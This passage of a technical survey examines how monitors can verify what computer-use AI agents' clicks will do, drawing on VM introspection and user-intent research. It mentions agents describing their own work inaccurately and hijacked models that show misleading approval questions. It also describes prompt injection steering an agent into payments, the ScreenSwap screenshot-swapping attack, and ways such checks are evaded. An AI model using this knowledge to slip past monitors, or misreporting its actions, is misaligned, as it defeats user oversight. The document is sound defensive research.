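A healthy kernel can also cause false alarms. It has to update several pointers to insert a record into a doubly linked list, and a snapshot taken halfway through will show a list that looks corrupted.

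Some violations do not show up in any single snapshot. For example, a malicious kernel module could copy data from a program's memory into the queue of outgoing network packets. Linux does not record which process or connection a packet at that point in the queue came from. A snapshot contains the packet but not how it got there, so the monitor cannot easily determine whether a program sent it legitimately. The monitor would have to follow the sequence of operations, which would be considerably slower.

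### Asking the guest for evidence

Jain and colleagues doubted that gradual improvements would eventually remove all trust in the guest. They suggested modifying guests to provide evidence that the hypervisor can easily check, an approach called paraverification. Their example was InkTag, a system that allows a trusted application to use an untrusted operating system. When the application wants the contents of a file to appear in its memory, InkTag works roughly as follows:

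1. The application asks the operating system for the file and also reports its request to the hypervisor.
2. The operating system changes the application's page tables and tells the hypervisor which request the change is for.
3. The hypervisor checks that the change affects the right part of memory and that the application will resume in a sensible state. It also compares the file's contents with stored hashes, which are short fingerprints of the correct data.

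The operating system can still refuse to cooperate, but false information about the file should fail the check. The hypervisor needs the trusted application to report what it requested, but does not need to reconstruct how the operating system found the file. Jain and colleagues offered paraverification as a direction for research and acknowledged that it would not suit the usual problems of introspection, such as finding malicious programs.

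Wizard, an earlier monitor by Srivastava and colleagues, intercepts the requests that programs make to the kernel and compares them with the hardware operations that follow, instead of relying on the guest's data structures. In a test, it detected a keylogger hidden in the kernel because the kernel performed hardware operations that were not part of its normal handling of requests. The overhead ranged from 0% to 25%. Wizard avoids the problem of false data in the guest's memory, but it needs an accurate model of what an unmodified kernel does with each request, and an attack that produces the same pattern of hardware operations would go undetected.

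### Progress since 2014

Some recent systems protect the monitor from a new threat, the hypervisor. Cloud customers can rent confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields from the cloud provider, so a monitor in the hypervisor can no longer read it. 00SEVen solved this problem on AMD processors by running a monitor inside the virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) solved it on Arm processors by placing the monitor in a trusted software layer outside the virtual machine.

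RealmEye suspends the guest during a scan, so the guest cannot alter its memory halfway through. It can also schedule scans without informing the hypervisor, which prevents a malicious hypervisor from warning a rootkit in advance. These measures address some of the timing attacks that worried Jain and colleagues, though a periodic scan can still miss a short-lived change.

Qu and colleagues designed RealmEye to produce trustworthy results even when a rootkit fully controls the guest's kernel. RealmEye doesn't ask the guest's operating system for information, but it finds processes by following the guest's own process list, using field positions taken from a copy of the kernel. They tested it in a simulation because no commercial hardware of this type was available. RealmEye found a process hidden by Diamorphine, a rootkit that hides processes from ps but leaves them in the kernel's list.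 It would have missed a process that a rootkit had removed from the list, which Srivastava and colleagues showed can be done, and a rootkit that changed the meaning of the fields could have misled the scan.

RealmEye also checks whether entries in the system call table point outside the kernel's code. This check can expose some rootkits, but it does not establish that the process list is complete, so the strong gap remains. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) still defines the semantic gap as the hypervisor's inability to reconstruct the meaning of resource accesses inside the guest. This definition is too pessimistic for a benign guest, as Fu and Lin's results show, but reasonable for a hostile one.

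### Applications that describe themselves

For a monitor of a computer-use agent, an accessibility tree is much like the kernel's process list, because in both cases the observed software supplies the description. Similar attacks are possible, since an application can mislabel a payment button or omit a button from the tree while keeping it clickable. Comparing the tree with a screenshot would reveal a button labelled "Pay" on the screen and "Cancel" in the tree. But if both labels read "Cancel" and the click still makes a payment, the comparison would miss it, just as Livewire would miss a process absent from both of its sources.

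This problem extends beyond virtual machines and screens. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) analyses 75 security incidents in which data passed a correctly implemented check of its form but lacked some property that the receiving system relied on. In the SolarWinds attack, a software update had a valid signature, but the signature did not show that the update had been built from the intended source code. The paper selected incidents that included such a check, so the number does not indicate how common the problem is. An accessibility tree can likewise be well formed and still misdescribe what a button does.

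Like a memory snapshot, a screenshot also leaves out earlier events. It does not show the copying that determines what Ctrl+V will paste, just as a snapshot of the guest does not show how data got into an outgoing packet.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to the information available. A hypervisor can read all the memory of a suspended guest, including the code that determines how the kernel uses each field, so its main difficulty with swapped fields is interpreting them. A monitor that receives only the screenshot of "Send to Anna Berg?" doesn't have the address to interpret. However, it is more practical for a harness to check synchronously, because a computer-use agent sends comparatively few inputs and a guest writes to memory millions of times a second.

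The most important difference is where the attack comes from. In the strong gap, an attacker may control the guest's kernel. A computer-use agent often works with a mail program from a reputable developer, and the attack comes from a message the program displays. As long as the message cannot alter the program, a monitor can reliably read the recipient's address from the program's data. The weak gap remains, and closing it may take more work than it did for virtual machines. A tool for Linux is useful on many computers, but a screen monitor must be adapted to each application the agent uses, and a web application can change at any time.

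On a website run by an attacker, the strong gap returns, because the attacker controls the DOM as well as the visible page. The monitor can still use facts that come from the browser, such as the site's address. Reputable applications also display text written by attackers. A sender can choose "Anna Berg" as a display name, and the mail program will pass it on unchanged. The monitor therefore has to distinguish text supplied by outsiders from the program's own labels and from fields such as the actual email address.

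Developers of such applications could also adopt a form of paraverification. Before acting on a click, the mail program would declare the address and contents of the message it was about to send. The monitor would apply its policy to the declaration, and the mail server would release the message only if it matched the declaration. If the mail program declared one address and tried to send to another, the server could stop the message.

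## Inferring what a person meant from mouse and keyboard input

A mail program can accurately declare every outgoing message without showing whether its user wanted to send it. From about 2005, security researchers tried to infer what the user wanted from mouse and keyboard input. They were worried about malware that uses a person's own computer and accounts to send spam or move money. Such malware can produce a valid request, but it cannot press a physical key.

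### Input shortly before a request

*BINDER* (Cui, Katz and Tan, 2005) is based on the observation that user input directly or indirectly triggers most network activity on a personal computer. Malware tends to run in the background, where it receives no input. BINDER therefore treated an outgoing connection without any related user input as a sign of a break-in.

Not-a-Bot passed the same kind of evidence to the server. A small trusted component beneath the operating system certified that someone had used the keyboard or mouse around the time of a request, and the server could treat certified requests more favourably. Gummadi (2009), in *Not-a-Bot (NAB)*, used keyboard and mouse records from 328 users at Intel and traces of spam and other attacks to estimate that the system would remove more than 92% of the spam that got past a well-tuned filter, without marking any legitimate email as spam.

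Timing shows that a person was active, but not what they were doing. Shuang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Inputs and Context to Verify User Intentions in Internet Services*, point out that malware can wait until the user is busy in an unrelated program and then send a forged payment, which looks legitimate because the keystrokes are real.

### Buttons that carry a permission

A click would be better evidence if its meaning were fixed in advance. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues tried to do this with access control gadgets, which are buttons that grant a permission when clicked. A photo app, for example, leaves a space in its window for a camera gadget. A trusted program that controls the camera draws the button there and receives any click on it. After a click, the program takes one picture and gives it to the app, which never gets direct access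 to the camera.

The kernel makes sure the user has seen the button. It activates the button only after the whole button has been visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't move it under the pointer just before a click. If anything covers part of the button, the kernel deactivates it. Applications cannot generate clicks for one another, so a click on the button must come from a physical device. The kernel does not need to interpret the rest of the interface, because it already has a record of what the button grants and to which app.

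Roesner and colleagues examined known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox that involved access to the user's data and devices. They judged that their design would eliminate 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. In a separate survey of 100 popular Android apps, 91 needed such access only in direct response to something the user did. The other nine included apps that react to incoming text messages, where there is no click to authorise access when the message arrives.

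The gadgets control when an app gets access and which app gets it. The design does not cover what the app then does with that access. A dishonest developer could trick people into clicking, for instance by using location gadgets as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe. Every application has to adopt the gadgets before they can protect anything.

*Overhaul*, by Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, gives up some precision to protect existing Linux programs without changing them. It lets a program use the camera, microphone, clipboard or screen contents only if the program received real input within the previous two seconds. They found that a limit of less than one second could block legitimate programs.

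Ordinary software complicates this rule. If a user starts a screenshot tool from a launcher, the launcher receives the keystrokes, but the tool reads the screen. Overhaul therefore passes on the time of the last input whenever one program starts another or sends it a message. The rule still breaks some functions, such as delayed capture in several screenshot tools, because the permission expires during the few seconds before the tool takes the picture.

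One of the three researchers ran spyware for 21 days on two of their own computers. It collected passwords, emails and screenshots of a bank account from the unprotected computer and nothing from the one with Overhaul. The spyware ran in the background and received no input, which is the case Overhaul handles best. If the user clicks in a program for one purpose and the program turns on the microphone for another, Overhaul allows it and displays an alert.

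Overhaul also has to recognise clicks that software generates. The Linux window system it modifies marks some of these as artificial, but not those created through its facility for testing interfaces, so Onarlioglu and colleagues changed it to record the origin of each event. Harnesses for computer-use agents often use this testing facility, so Overhaul would disregard their clicks and refuse the agent's programs access to the microphone. A harness could imitate a hardware mouse more closely, but if Overhaul then accepted its clicks as real, a click would no longer be evidence that a person was present.

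### Gyrus and the $2 payment

None of these systems checks the content of a request. In *Gyrus*, Jang, Chung and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send a friend $2 through PayPal. The click shows that the user wants to make a payment, but not how much or to whom. Malware could send $2,000 to a stranger instead, and the timing of the click would still look right.

A monitor beneath the operating system can record every keystroke, but keystrokes alone don't determine what text the user entered. If the user types "20" and presses Backspace, the result is "2" only if the cursor was at the end. The monitor would have to track which text box has the focus, where the cursor is and what each program does with its special keys. Jang and colleagues concluded that this would mean reconstructing the entire windowing system and the logic of its text boxes, and they gave up the idea.

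They used the screen instead. Most programs that handle text show the user's words on the screen, and the user corrects any mistakes. The text on the screen when the user clicks Send is therefore a good record of what the user meant. They called the resulting rule "What You See Is What You Send".

Gyrus runs the user's programs in a virtual machine that malware may control completely, and keeps its own trusted parts outside. It works as follows:

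1. An untrusted program inside the virtual machine, the UI monitor, reads the text boxes through the Windows accessibility interface and reports their contents and positions.
2. A trusted overlay outside the virtual machine draws the same text in the same places, covering the original boxes. Software inside cannot alter it.
3. The user types as usual, reads the text in the overlay and corrects any mistakes.
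4. When the user clicks, Gyrus holds the click back for a moment and asks the UI monitor whether it is on a button such as Send. If so, Gyrus copies the text from the overlay and stores it as an authorisation.
5. The program sends its request to the network. A trusted proxy compares the text in the request with the stored authorisations and blocks the request if none matches.

If malware changes the payment to $2,000 after the click, the proxy finds no authorisation for that amount. If malware makes the UI monitor report $2,000 before the click, the overlay displays $2,000, and the user can notice and correct it. Gyrus gets around the strong semantic gap in an unusual way, by taking information from a possibly hostile system and having a person check it before relying on it. Jang and colleagues called this reflective verification.

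The method only works for text that the user can see. Malware might alter a paragraph after the user has scrolled past it, so the overlay accepts only single, continuous edits in the visible part of a text box. Any other change turns the box's border from green to red, and the user has to check the text again. If the user pastes text that is too long for the box, part of it is hidden, so Jang and colleagues advise scrolling through it.

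A Gyrus authorisation describes the content of a message, so it does not have to expire after a few seconds. Gyrus can therefore handle an email that the user writes offline and the program sends later, which BINDER and Not-a-Bot cannot do.

Jang and colleagues tested Gyrus with Windows Live Mail, with Yahoo Messenger and Twitter through a program called Digsby, and with the Gmail, Facebook and PayPal websites. They ran three pieces of spam malware and also injected scripts into the three websites to submit content automatically. Gyrus blocked every attack and let the user's own messages through. It took an average of 39 milliseconds to display typed text and 43 milliseconds to process a click that sends something, delays most people would not notice.

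None of these attacks was designed to defeat Gyrus, and Jang and colleagues discussed such attacks without testing them. A compromised UI monitor could swap the subject and body of an email, or report an ordinary click as a click on Send and so release an unfinished message. In either case the attacker can use only text that the user has typed and seen, which rules out most profitable fraud. Gyrus also doesn't keep passwords secret, so a thief could still steal one and make a payment from another computer.

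Gyrus could not support programs that encode their network traffic in a complicated or proprietary way, because the proxy could not find the user's text in it. It also left out requests that users don't knowingly make, such as image downloads when a page opens. Each supported program needs a description of its buttons, text boxes and network requests. The Gmail description fitted a version of the compose window that was available only until July 2013. Jang and colleagues expected such changes to be rare, but the changes are a practical problem for a monitor that has to cover whatever websites an agent visits.

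### Attested Intentions and the position of the mouse

Gyrus protects the text boxes but not the rest of the page. Shuang and colleagues object that malware could swap the OK and Cancel buttons. A user trying to cancel a payment would then confirm it, and the amount and recipient would still match what the user had typed.

The Attested Intentions (AINT) design checks the whole display. A trusted hypervisor records the screen and the user's input. An enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system, compares the recording with how the online service intended the page to look. If they match, the enclave itself builds the request from the recorded input and signs it for the server.

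AINT returns to raw input, so it faces the difficulty that Jang and colleagues had avoided. A mouse reports only movements, so the hypervisor has to get the pointer's position some other way. It could ask the operating system, but the operating system may be hostile. The hypervisor could instead add up the movements itself, but some keyboard shortcuts make the pointer jump, which makes the total wrong.

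AINT uses semantic synchronization, which forces the system into a known state so that the hypervisor and the operating system start from the same point. At the beginning of a session, the hypervisor sends the operating system a request to move the pointer to a fixed position, say (0, 0). If the mouse then moves 300 pixels right and 200 down, and then another 340 right and 220 down, the pointer should be at (640, 420). If the operating system does not carry out the request, the recorded input will not match what happens on the screen, and the check will fail.

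Pasted text is harder to infer because AINT would have to search the earlier recording for the text the user highlighted when copying. This could fail because some web pages have a button that copies text in a single click. Shuang and colleagues decided that handling such cases would add far too much code to the trusted computing base. AINT instead prohibits pasting during a session, along with auto-complete, virtual keyboards and Backspace. Shuang and colleagues presented the design without testing it.

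Semantic synchronization is easier with an agent than with a person. A harness already supplies absolute coordinates, and before each task it can clear the clipboard and open a new browser window of a set size. A person would not tolerate these resets several times an hour. But the state remains known only until the agent opens a page or program that changes it in a way the monitor cannot follow.

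### What vWitness added

By 2023 the same group had returned to reading the user's text from the screen. *vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023) describes a trusted observer that takes screenshots of a web form while a person fills it in. The server supplies a specification of how the page should look and where the input fields are. An image-recognition model checks whether each character and picture on the screen matches the specification, allowing for harmless differences between browsers and fonts. The check would fail if the labels on two buttons were swapped.

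vWitness asks an untrusted browser extension what the user entered, then checks the answer against the screenshot. It accepts a change to a field only if the page shows a cursor or another sign of focus there and the keyboard or mouse was active at the time. When the user submits the form, vWitness compares the request with the recorded entries and signs it if they match. The user can paste and delete freely because vWitness checks the reported entry only against the text on the screen.

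Malware could try to display the correct page only while vWitness takes a screenshot, so vWitness waits a random time of up to half a second between screenshots. In tests, it judged pages and interactions with 99.97% accuracy and added an average of 197 milliseconds to a session. It cannot check videos, third-party advertisements or the contents of an uploaded file, and it needs an honest server to cooperate. It is therefore much better suited to a bank's payment form than to an arbitrary website.

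### The person behind the input

Gyrus, AINT and vWitness all depend on a person who reads the screen and corrects mistakes. In a master's thesis on AINT, Shuang calls this assumption implicit confirmation, meaning a user who sees the text and leaves it alone has agreed to it. The simpler systems also depend on a person. Not-a-Bot, for example, relies on keystrokes only because malware cannot press a key.

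A computer-use agent also looks at the screen and corrects mistakes. If malware changed its $2 payment to $2,000, a capable agent might well notice in the next screenshot. But the agent checks the screen against its current goal, which an attacker may have supplied. Suppose a web page uses prompt injection to persuade the agent to pay an attacker $2,000. The agent types the amount, checks that it is displayed correctly and clicks the button. Gyrus would find that the request matches the text on the screen, and vWitness would find that the page was genuine. All three checks would pass, although the user never wanted the payment.

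These systems could still protect an agent's request from malware that alters it on the way to the server. But if the agent's harness ran inside the virtual machine, its screenshots would show the program's own text and not Gyrus's overlay, so the agent would check a different text from the one that Gyrus authorises.

### Asking the user to confirm

When there is no implicit confirmation, a monitor can prompt the user for explicit confirmation. Companies that offer computer-use agents all use some version of this, but they differ in who decides when to prompt.

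OpenAI initially relied heavily on the model to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It trained Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025, to ask before completing actions such as placing an order or sending an email. In OpenAI's test on 607 tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. This is useful protection against ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked, and an attacker who has hijacked the model can try to stop it from asking.

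When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model in October 2025, a safety service outside the model reviewed each action the model proposed. The service could mark an action as requiring confirmation, and Google's terms prohibited developers from bypassing that requirement. Microsoft's research agent Magentic-UI, also from 2025, sorted its tools by whether they always, never or sometimes needed approval, and a language model judged the uncertain cases. Anthropic leaves the mechanism to developers but advises them to have a person confirm financial transactions, agreements to terms of service and other decisions with real consequences.

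The person also needs an accurate description of what they are approving. In a product like Operator, the model writes the approval question. A hijacked model could display "Shall I save this draft?" and then click Send. Google's interface attached a written explanation to the proposed action. The explanation helps the user understand why the system requests approval, but it can be wrong about what a click will do.

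The harness could write the description itself instead of relying on the model. But its only certain information is the position of the click, and hardly anyone can judge an action from that. Adding a screenshot would not always help, because neither a person nor the monitor can determine from the "Send to Anna Berg?" dialog which address is behind the name. To write a readable and reliable description, the harness needs the actual address from a trusted source.

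### What an approval covers

When a user answers "yes" in a chat with an agent, the model receives the answer as more text and then chooses its next clicks. Unless the harness compares those clicks with the question the user answered, the agent can make a different payment from the one the user approved.

Google's 2025 interface tied approval more closely to the action, because the request for confirmation came with a particular click at particular coordinates. OpenAI's first interface for developers similarly attached its safety warnings to individual actions. In both, the developer's program performed the action and reported the acknowledgement with the result. Neither company could tell from that message whether a person had read the warning or the program had acknowledged it automatically.

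Even a program that does not deceive the user ties the approval only to the click's coordinates. If a notification covers the button while the user is reading the question, the approved click goes to the notification. The link between approval and action is weaker still when the model writes a short program to operate the interface, as OpenAI now recommends for GPT-6 Astra. A user who approves a loop that clicks the first item in a list ten times has not seen which ten items it will click.

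Gyrus is a better model for tying an approval to its effect. Its authorisation contains the recipient and the text, and the proxy releases only a request that matches both. An agent's harness could similarly store the approved amount and payee, and a later checkpoint could refuse any other payment. Any payment would then match what the user meant to approve, whatever the agent clicked, as long as the user had seen the correct amount and payee.

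A secure confirmation page does not guarantee that the user wanted the request they confirmed. *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests* (Shuang, Wong and Lie, 2020) gives two reasons. The user may already have been misled by the unprotected pages that came before, and so sincerely confirm the wrong thing. An attacker can also show a series of harmless pop-ups that look like the real confirmation, so that the user gets into the habit of clicking "yes" and does the same when the real one appears.

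### How carefully people approve

Asking the user to confirm every action soon produces too many prompts. Qwen's agent averaged 18.8 actions per task, so a user who delegated 20 tasks a day would answer about 376 prompts daily. Nearly all would concern harmless steps such as opening a menu. Roesner and colleagues observe that when users already want what a prompt would allow, they see the prompt as unnecessary and learn to ignore it.

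Evidence from older software supports this concern. In a 2012 study of Android, which at the time listed an app's permissions before installation, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Just 3% of respondents in a related survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Onarlioglu and colleagues cite research finding that Windows users often dismissed security prompts carelessly or disabled them completely.

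People do not ignore every warning, though. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in both browsers. A warning's design and how often it is a false alarm probably both affect whether people heed it, so a rare, specific prompt is more likely to work than a routine one.

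The test of Overhaul's alerts had a more favourable result. Onarlioglu and colleagues asked 46 computer science students to search for something on the internet while a hidden program tried to use the camera. Overhaul blocked the attempt and displayed an alert. Twenty-four students stopped immediately to report it, 16 noticed it but carried on until asked, and six noticed nothing unusual. The students had volunteered to test a "defensive security system", saw the alert only once, and had no decision to make because the camera was already blocked. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to prompts when they see hundreds a day.

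The best figures for AI agents come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the commands may have been harmless, so this rate does not prove that users were careless. It also does not measure how often people approve a harmful action that appears among many harmless ones, which is the important figure.

Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may well be a better use of their attention, but it doesn't prevent a payment that goes through before they step in.

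Anthropic responded to the high approval rate by adding an automatic mode to Claude Code, in which a classifier decides which actions may go ahead without a person's approval. An agent that uses a screen could reduce its approval prompts in the same way, but the classifier would have to recognise the one click in several hundred that sends money.

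## Working out what an agent's click will do before it happens

To recognise a click that will send money or mail, a checker has to work out from the click's coordinates what the click will do before the input reaches the application. It can use four sources: the pixels around the click together with the agent's stated reason for clicking, the labels in the interface's structure, the application's code, or the application's own prediction of the result.

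Suppose a user asks an agent to email the weekly report to Anna Berg, a colleague. The agent writes the message, the mail program displays "Send to Anna Berg?", and the agent proposes `click(640, 420)` to press Send. The click could go wrong in at least three ways. The agent may have misjudged the button's position, so the click lands on Discard. The address behind the name may belong to an outsider. Or a hostile web page may have led the agent to attach a file of passwords.

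### How accurately agents click

Grounding is the task of finding a control's position from a description such as "the Send button". Benchmarks usually count an answer as correct if the predicted point falls inside the control's box.

OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult test with high-resolution screenshots of professional software. Current models do far better. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.8% for GPT-5.5 alone and 87.9% when it could zoom in. The method gives the model a list of the text and controls detected on the screen and their positions. The model chooses a region to enlarge and repeats this until it can propose a click. It then receives the picture with the proposed point marked, and accepts or rejects that point. Icons are still harder than text. With zooming, GPT-5.5 found 94.2% of the text targets but 77.8% of the icons.

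Scores also depend heavily on the test. SPARK, a method introduced in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), reached 94.3% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2 but only 44.7% on UI-Vision, where some descriptions give a control's function or location instead of its name. *GroundingPI* (2026) warns that near-perfect results on ScreenSpot-v2 do not mean grounding is solved.

An agent that clicks in the wrong place can often recover because the next screenshot shows the mistake, but not if the click has sent a message.

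### The picture and the stated reason

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a click on the wrong control as a security problem. Like Hardy's compiler, which was misled by a file name, a visual confused deputy misuses its authority, in this case because its picture of the screen is wrong. In the paper's definition, the agent chooses an action from a screenshot s′ and intends it for the control e<sub>perceived</sub>, but the coordinates belong to a different control, e<sub>actual</sub>, on the real display. The agent may have misjudged the position, an attacker may have altered the screenshot, or the screen may have changed before the click arrived.

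In the ScreenSwap attack, an attacker has compromised the harness of an agent that helps security analysts. The attacker's code swaps the pictures of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", in the screenshot before passing it to the model. A model that tries to acknowledge the alert then clicks the real reset button instead. The swap takes eight lines of Python, plus about 30 to locate the buttons. In the demonstration, a script rather than a model clicked where a deceived model would click, and the dialog for resetting credentials opened.

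Liu and colleagues argue that such an attack would blend in with ordinary misclicks, which they consider very common. But the benchmark they cite for this, *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), measures completed tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best single model tested, completed 43.3% of them, and an agent can fail a task without misclicking.

The defence that Liu and colleagues propose runs outside the agent and checks each click in about 14 milliseconds:

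1. An image channel cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls.
2. A text channel compares the agent's written reasoning with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions, such as saving a document or resetting everyone's passwords.
3. The check blocks the click if either channel finds that the closest match is a restricted example.

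The check has to take its own screenshot directly from the display, because a compromised harness could supply the altered one.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, simulating one correct and three wrong clicks on each. In the best configuration, the image channel decided whether to block each click, and the text channel could only add further blocks. This configuration blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and 11.2% of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong clicks caught with the share of blocks that were justified, was 0.915.

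That score would be much lower in normal use, because three quarters of the clicks in the test were wrong. If only 50 of every 1,000 clicks were wrong and the check performed as it did in the test, it would stop about 44 of them, along with about 106 of the 950 correct clicks. Roughly seven in ten blocks would then be mistakes, and the F1 score would be about 0.44.

The image channel fails when a button looks the same in harmless and harmful use. In 20 scenarios with neutral grey buttons, including Send, Confirm and Open, it caught none of the dangerous clicks, so its F1 score was 0. The text channel classified all 20 correctly because the agent's reasoning in the dangerous cases openly described the harm, such as sending stolen access keys.

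In another test, with 13 scenarios based on the OS-Harm benchmark, the combined check blocked all seven harmful clicks. Liu and colleagues count only one of these blocks as a real detection of a misplaced click. The check blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous, and it blocked a legitimate click on Send for the same reason.

For Anna Berg's message, the image channel might flag a click on Discard if its library lists that button as restricted. It cannot detect the wrong address or the password file, so catching either depends on what the agent writes about its purpose. If the agent writes "sending the weekly report to Anna Berg" while attaching the passwords, both channels are likely to allow the click.

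The stated reason can be false in several ways. A compromised harness can replace the text. A hijacked agent may have accepted the attacker's explanation, for example that Anna needs the file for an audit, and repeat it in good faith. Agents also describe their work inaccurately when no attacker is involved, as Kumar and colleagues found.

The tests provide little evidence about how well the text channel catches an agent that gives a false reason for its click. In two scenarios on the security dashboard, the agent's text mentioned a routine operation while its click would have hit the admin button. The text channel passed both, and the image channel caught them only because the button looked distinctive. The text channel did flag a third case, in which the agent described its action as routine maintenance. But in every scenario with a neutral button, where the image channel offers no help,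 the agent's reasoning revealed its purpose, so the tests never paired a neutral button with a false reason. A harmless stated reason is weak evidence that a click is safe, though a suspicious one is still worth acting on.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge further gaps. The check does not examine typed text, such as the body of an email or a terminal command, and it cannot verify an email's recipient. It evaluates each click alone, so it misses harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps. They also did not model an attacker who designs buttons or text to fool the classifier. Storing more examples does not reliably help. In one configuration, the share of safe actions that the check allowed fell from 50% to 17% when the number of text descriptions doubled.

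### Labels in the interface

An accessibility tree can remove much of the uncertainty about what is under the pointer. A screenshot may show only the word "Send", while the tree often also records whether the word belongs to a button, whether the button is enabled and whether it accepts a direct command to press it. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) presents a layer of tools that uses the tree first and falls back on the screenshot when necessary.

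Tactile combines the available evidence into a list of possible targets. It ranks the roles, names and states in the accessibility tree first, then text recognised in the screenshot, and finally the agent's own visual judgement. Each entry records where its information came from. If a button supports a native press command, Tactile can send the command directly to the button without using coordinates.

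In the example, the agent would choose the enabled Send button from the list, and Tactile would press it. A small error in position could no longer cause a click on Discard. A log entry that names the button is also more useful to a monitor than a pair of coordinates. But the label doesn't contain the address or the contents of the attachment, and it doesn't establish what the program will do after the press.

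Tactile raised the share of tasks that OpenAI's Codex agent completed within 100 steps from 41.1% to 50.0%. The improvement was larger in tasks where the applications supplied useful accessibility data (45.2% to 55.3%) than in the others (27.8% to 33.3%). Tactile has no policy to enforce, so these results don't measure how well it would stop an attack.

Liu, Zhong and Shi note that accessibility data can be missing, wrong, out of date or misleading. Chat histories in WeChat and video timelines in CapCut often require visual control. Even a well-described application can produce too much data. During a recorded Zoom task, the accessibility tree had 468 elements when the date picker was open. Tactile shortens the list before giving it to the model, and may leave out an element that matters. A security check would need the full list and accurate button labels.

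### The code behind the button

The label on a button is a claim about the code that will run. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, examine the code and attach a policy to it. Their system, CSAgent, does most of this work before anyone uses the agent:

1. A language model reads the application's source code. It finds the event handlers and the identifiers of the interface elements they belong to.
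2. A program-analysis tool traces which other functions each handler calls.
3. A language model uses the results to classify each function as normal, conditional or dangerous, and writes rules for the conditional ones. Developers can review and edit the rules.
4. When the agent proposes a click, CSAgent takes the current interface tree, finds the element at those coordinates and looks up its policy.
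5. CSAgent compares the rules with facts such as the user's request and the state of the system. It allows the click only if every rule holds, and otherwise can ask the user or tell the agent what is wrong.

The same function can have different rules for different purposes. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the user must have explicitly named the recipients of a new email, while an automatic reply must not contain sensitive information. A separate language model identifies the purpose from the user's original request, so a malicious web page that the agent reads later has no direct way to change which rules apply.

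When the agent clicks Send, CSAgent can trace the button to the function that sends email, even if the label is ambiguous. It can then block the email if the user never mentioned the recipient. But the click does not include an address, so CSAgent has to get it from the application or the system. If it receives only the name "Anna Berg", it has the same problem as a monitor looking at the dialog. It would stop the password file from being sent only if the policy had a rule about attachments.

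Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked an average of 99.36% of attacks across agents that use commands, functions and graphical interfaces. For graphical agents, which they tested with the Android benchmark AndroidWorld, 1.21% of the simulated attacks succeeded, compared with 5.09% under a system in which a language model wrote new rules before each action. CSAgent lowered the task completion rate on AndroidWorld by less than 5% and added less than 5% to the running time.

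The attacks on graphical agents paired user requests with actions that did not match them, like those an agent might take after going wrong. None involved an attacker who studied the policies to find a gap. CSAgent blocked every attack in the test after Gong and colleagues revised the policies, but the same attacks had already exposed the gaps, so this result does not show how CSAgent would handle new ones.

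CSAgent assumes that the operating system, the applications and the agent's harness are trustworthy, and that only the model is unreliable. This assumption fails on a website run by an attacker. CSAgent's automatic analysis of graphical applications also needs their source code, which users of commercial software rarely have. On AndroidWorld, each application had an average of 150 policies, so reviewing them carefully would take considerable work.

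### Rules about the predicted result

Knowing which function a click will call still leaves open what the function will do with the current data. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, ask the application's developer to supply that prediction. Their system, VeriSafe Agent, compares the prediction with logical rules derived from the user's instruction. For the weekly report, a rule might be:

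Message(recipient = "Anna Berg", attachment = "weekly report") → Send

The conditions on the left must hold before the agent may reach the objective on the right. Logicians call a rule of this form a Horn clause. The system works as follows:

1. The developer declares the facts that matter, such as a message's recipient and attachment. The developer also adds code to the Send button that reports these facts when someone clicks it. Each set of facts typically takes 5 to 10 lines.
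2. A language model translates the user's instruction into rules about the declared facts. A program checks the syntax. A second model call translates the rules back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the original instruction.
3. When the agent clicks Send, the added code runs before the normal handler and reports the state that the click would produce.
4. The verifier tests the rules against the reported state, and the normal handler runs only if the check succeeds. A fact that the application has not reported counts as a failed condition.

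The developer has written a prediction of what this particular button will do, so the verifier does not have to predict the behavior of an arbitrary program. This resembles paraverification, because the application declares what it is about to do.

VeriSafe Agent could stop the password file from being sent, since the attachment doesn't match the rule. It could also distinguish the colleague from the outsider if the mail program reported the full address. But the user said only "Anna Berg", and the language model can't derive an address from a name, so the rule would need the address from a trusted directory. VeriSafe Agent also compares text by similarity of meaning, so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". This is useful for dates but risky for email addresses, because addresses that differ by one letter can belong to different people.

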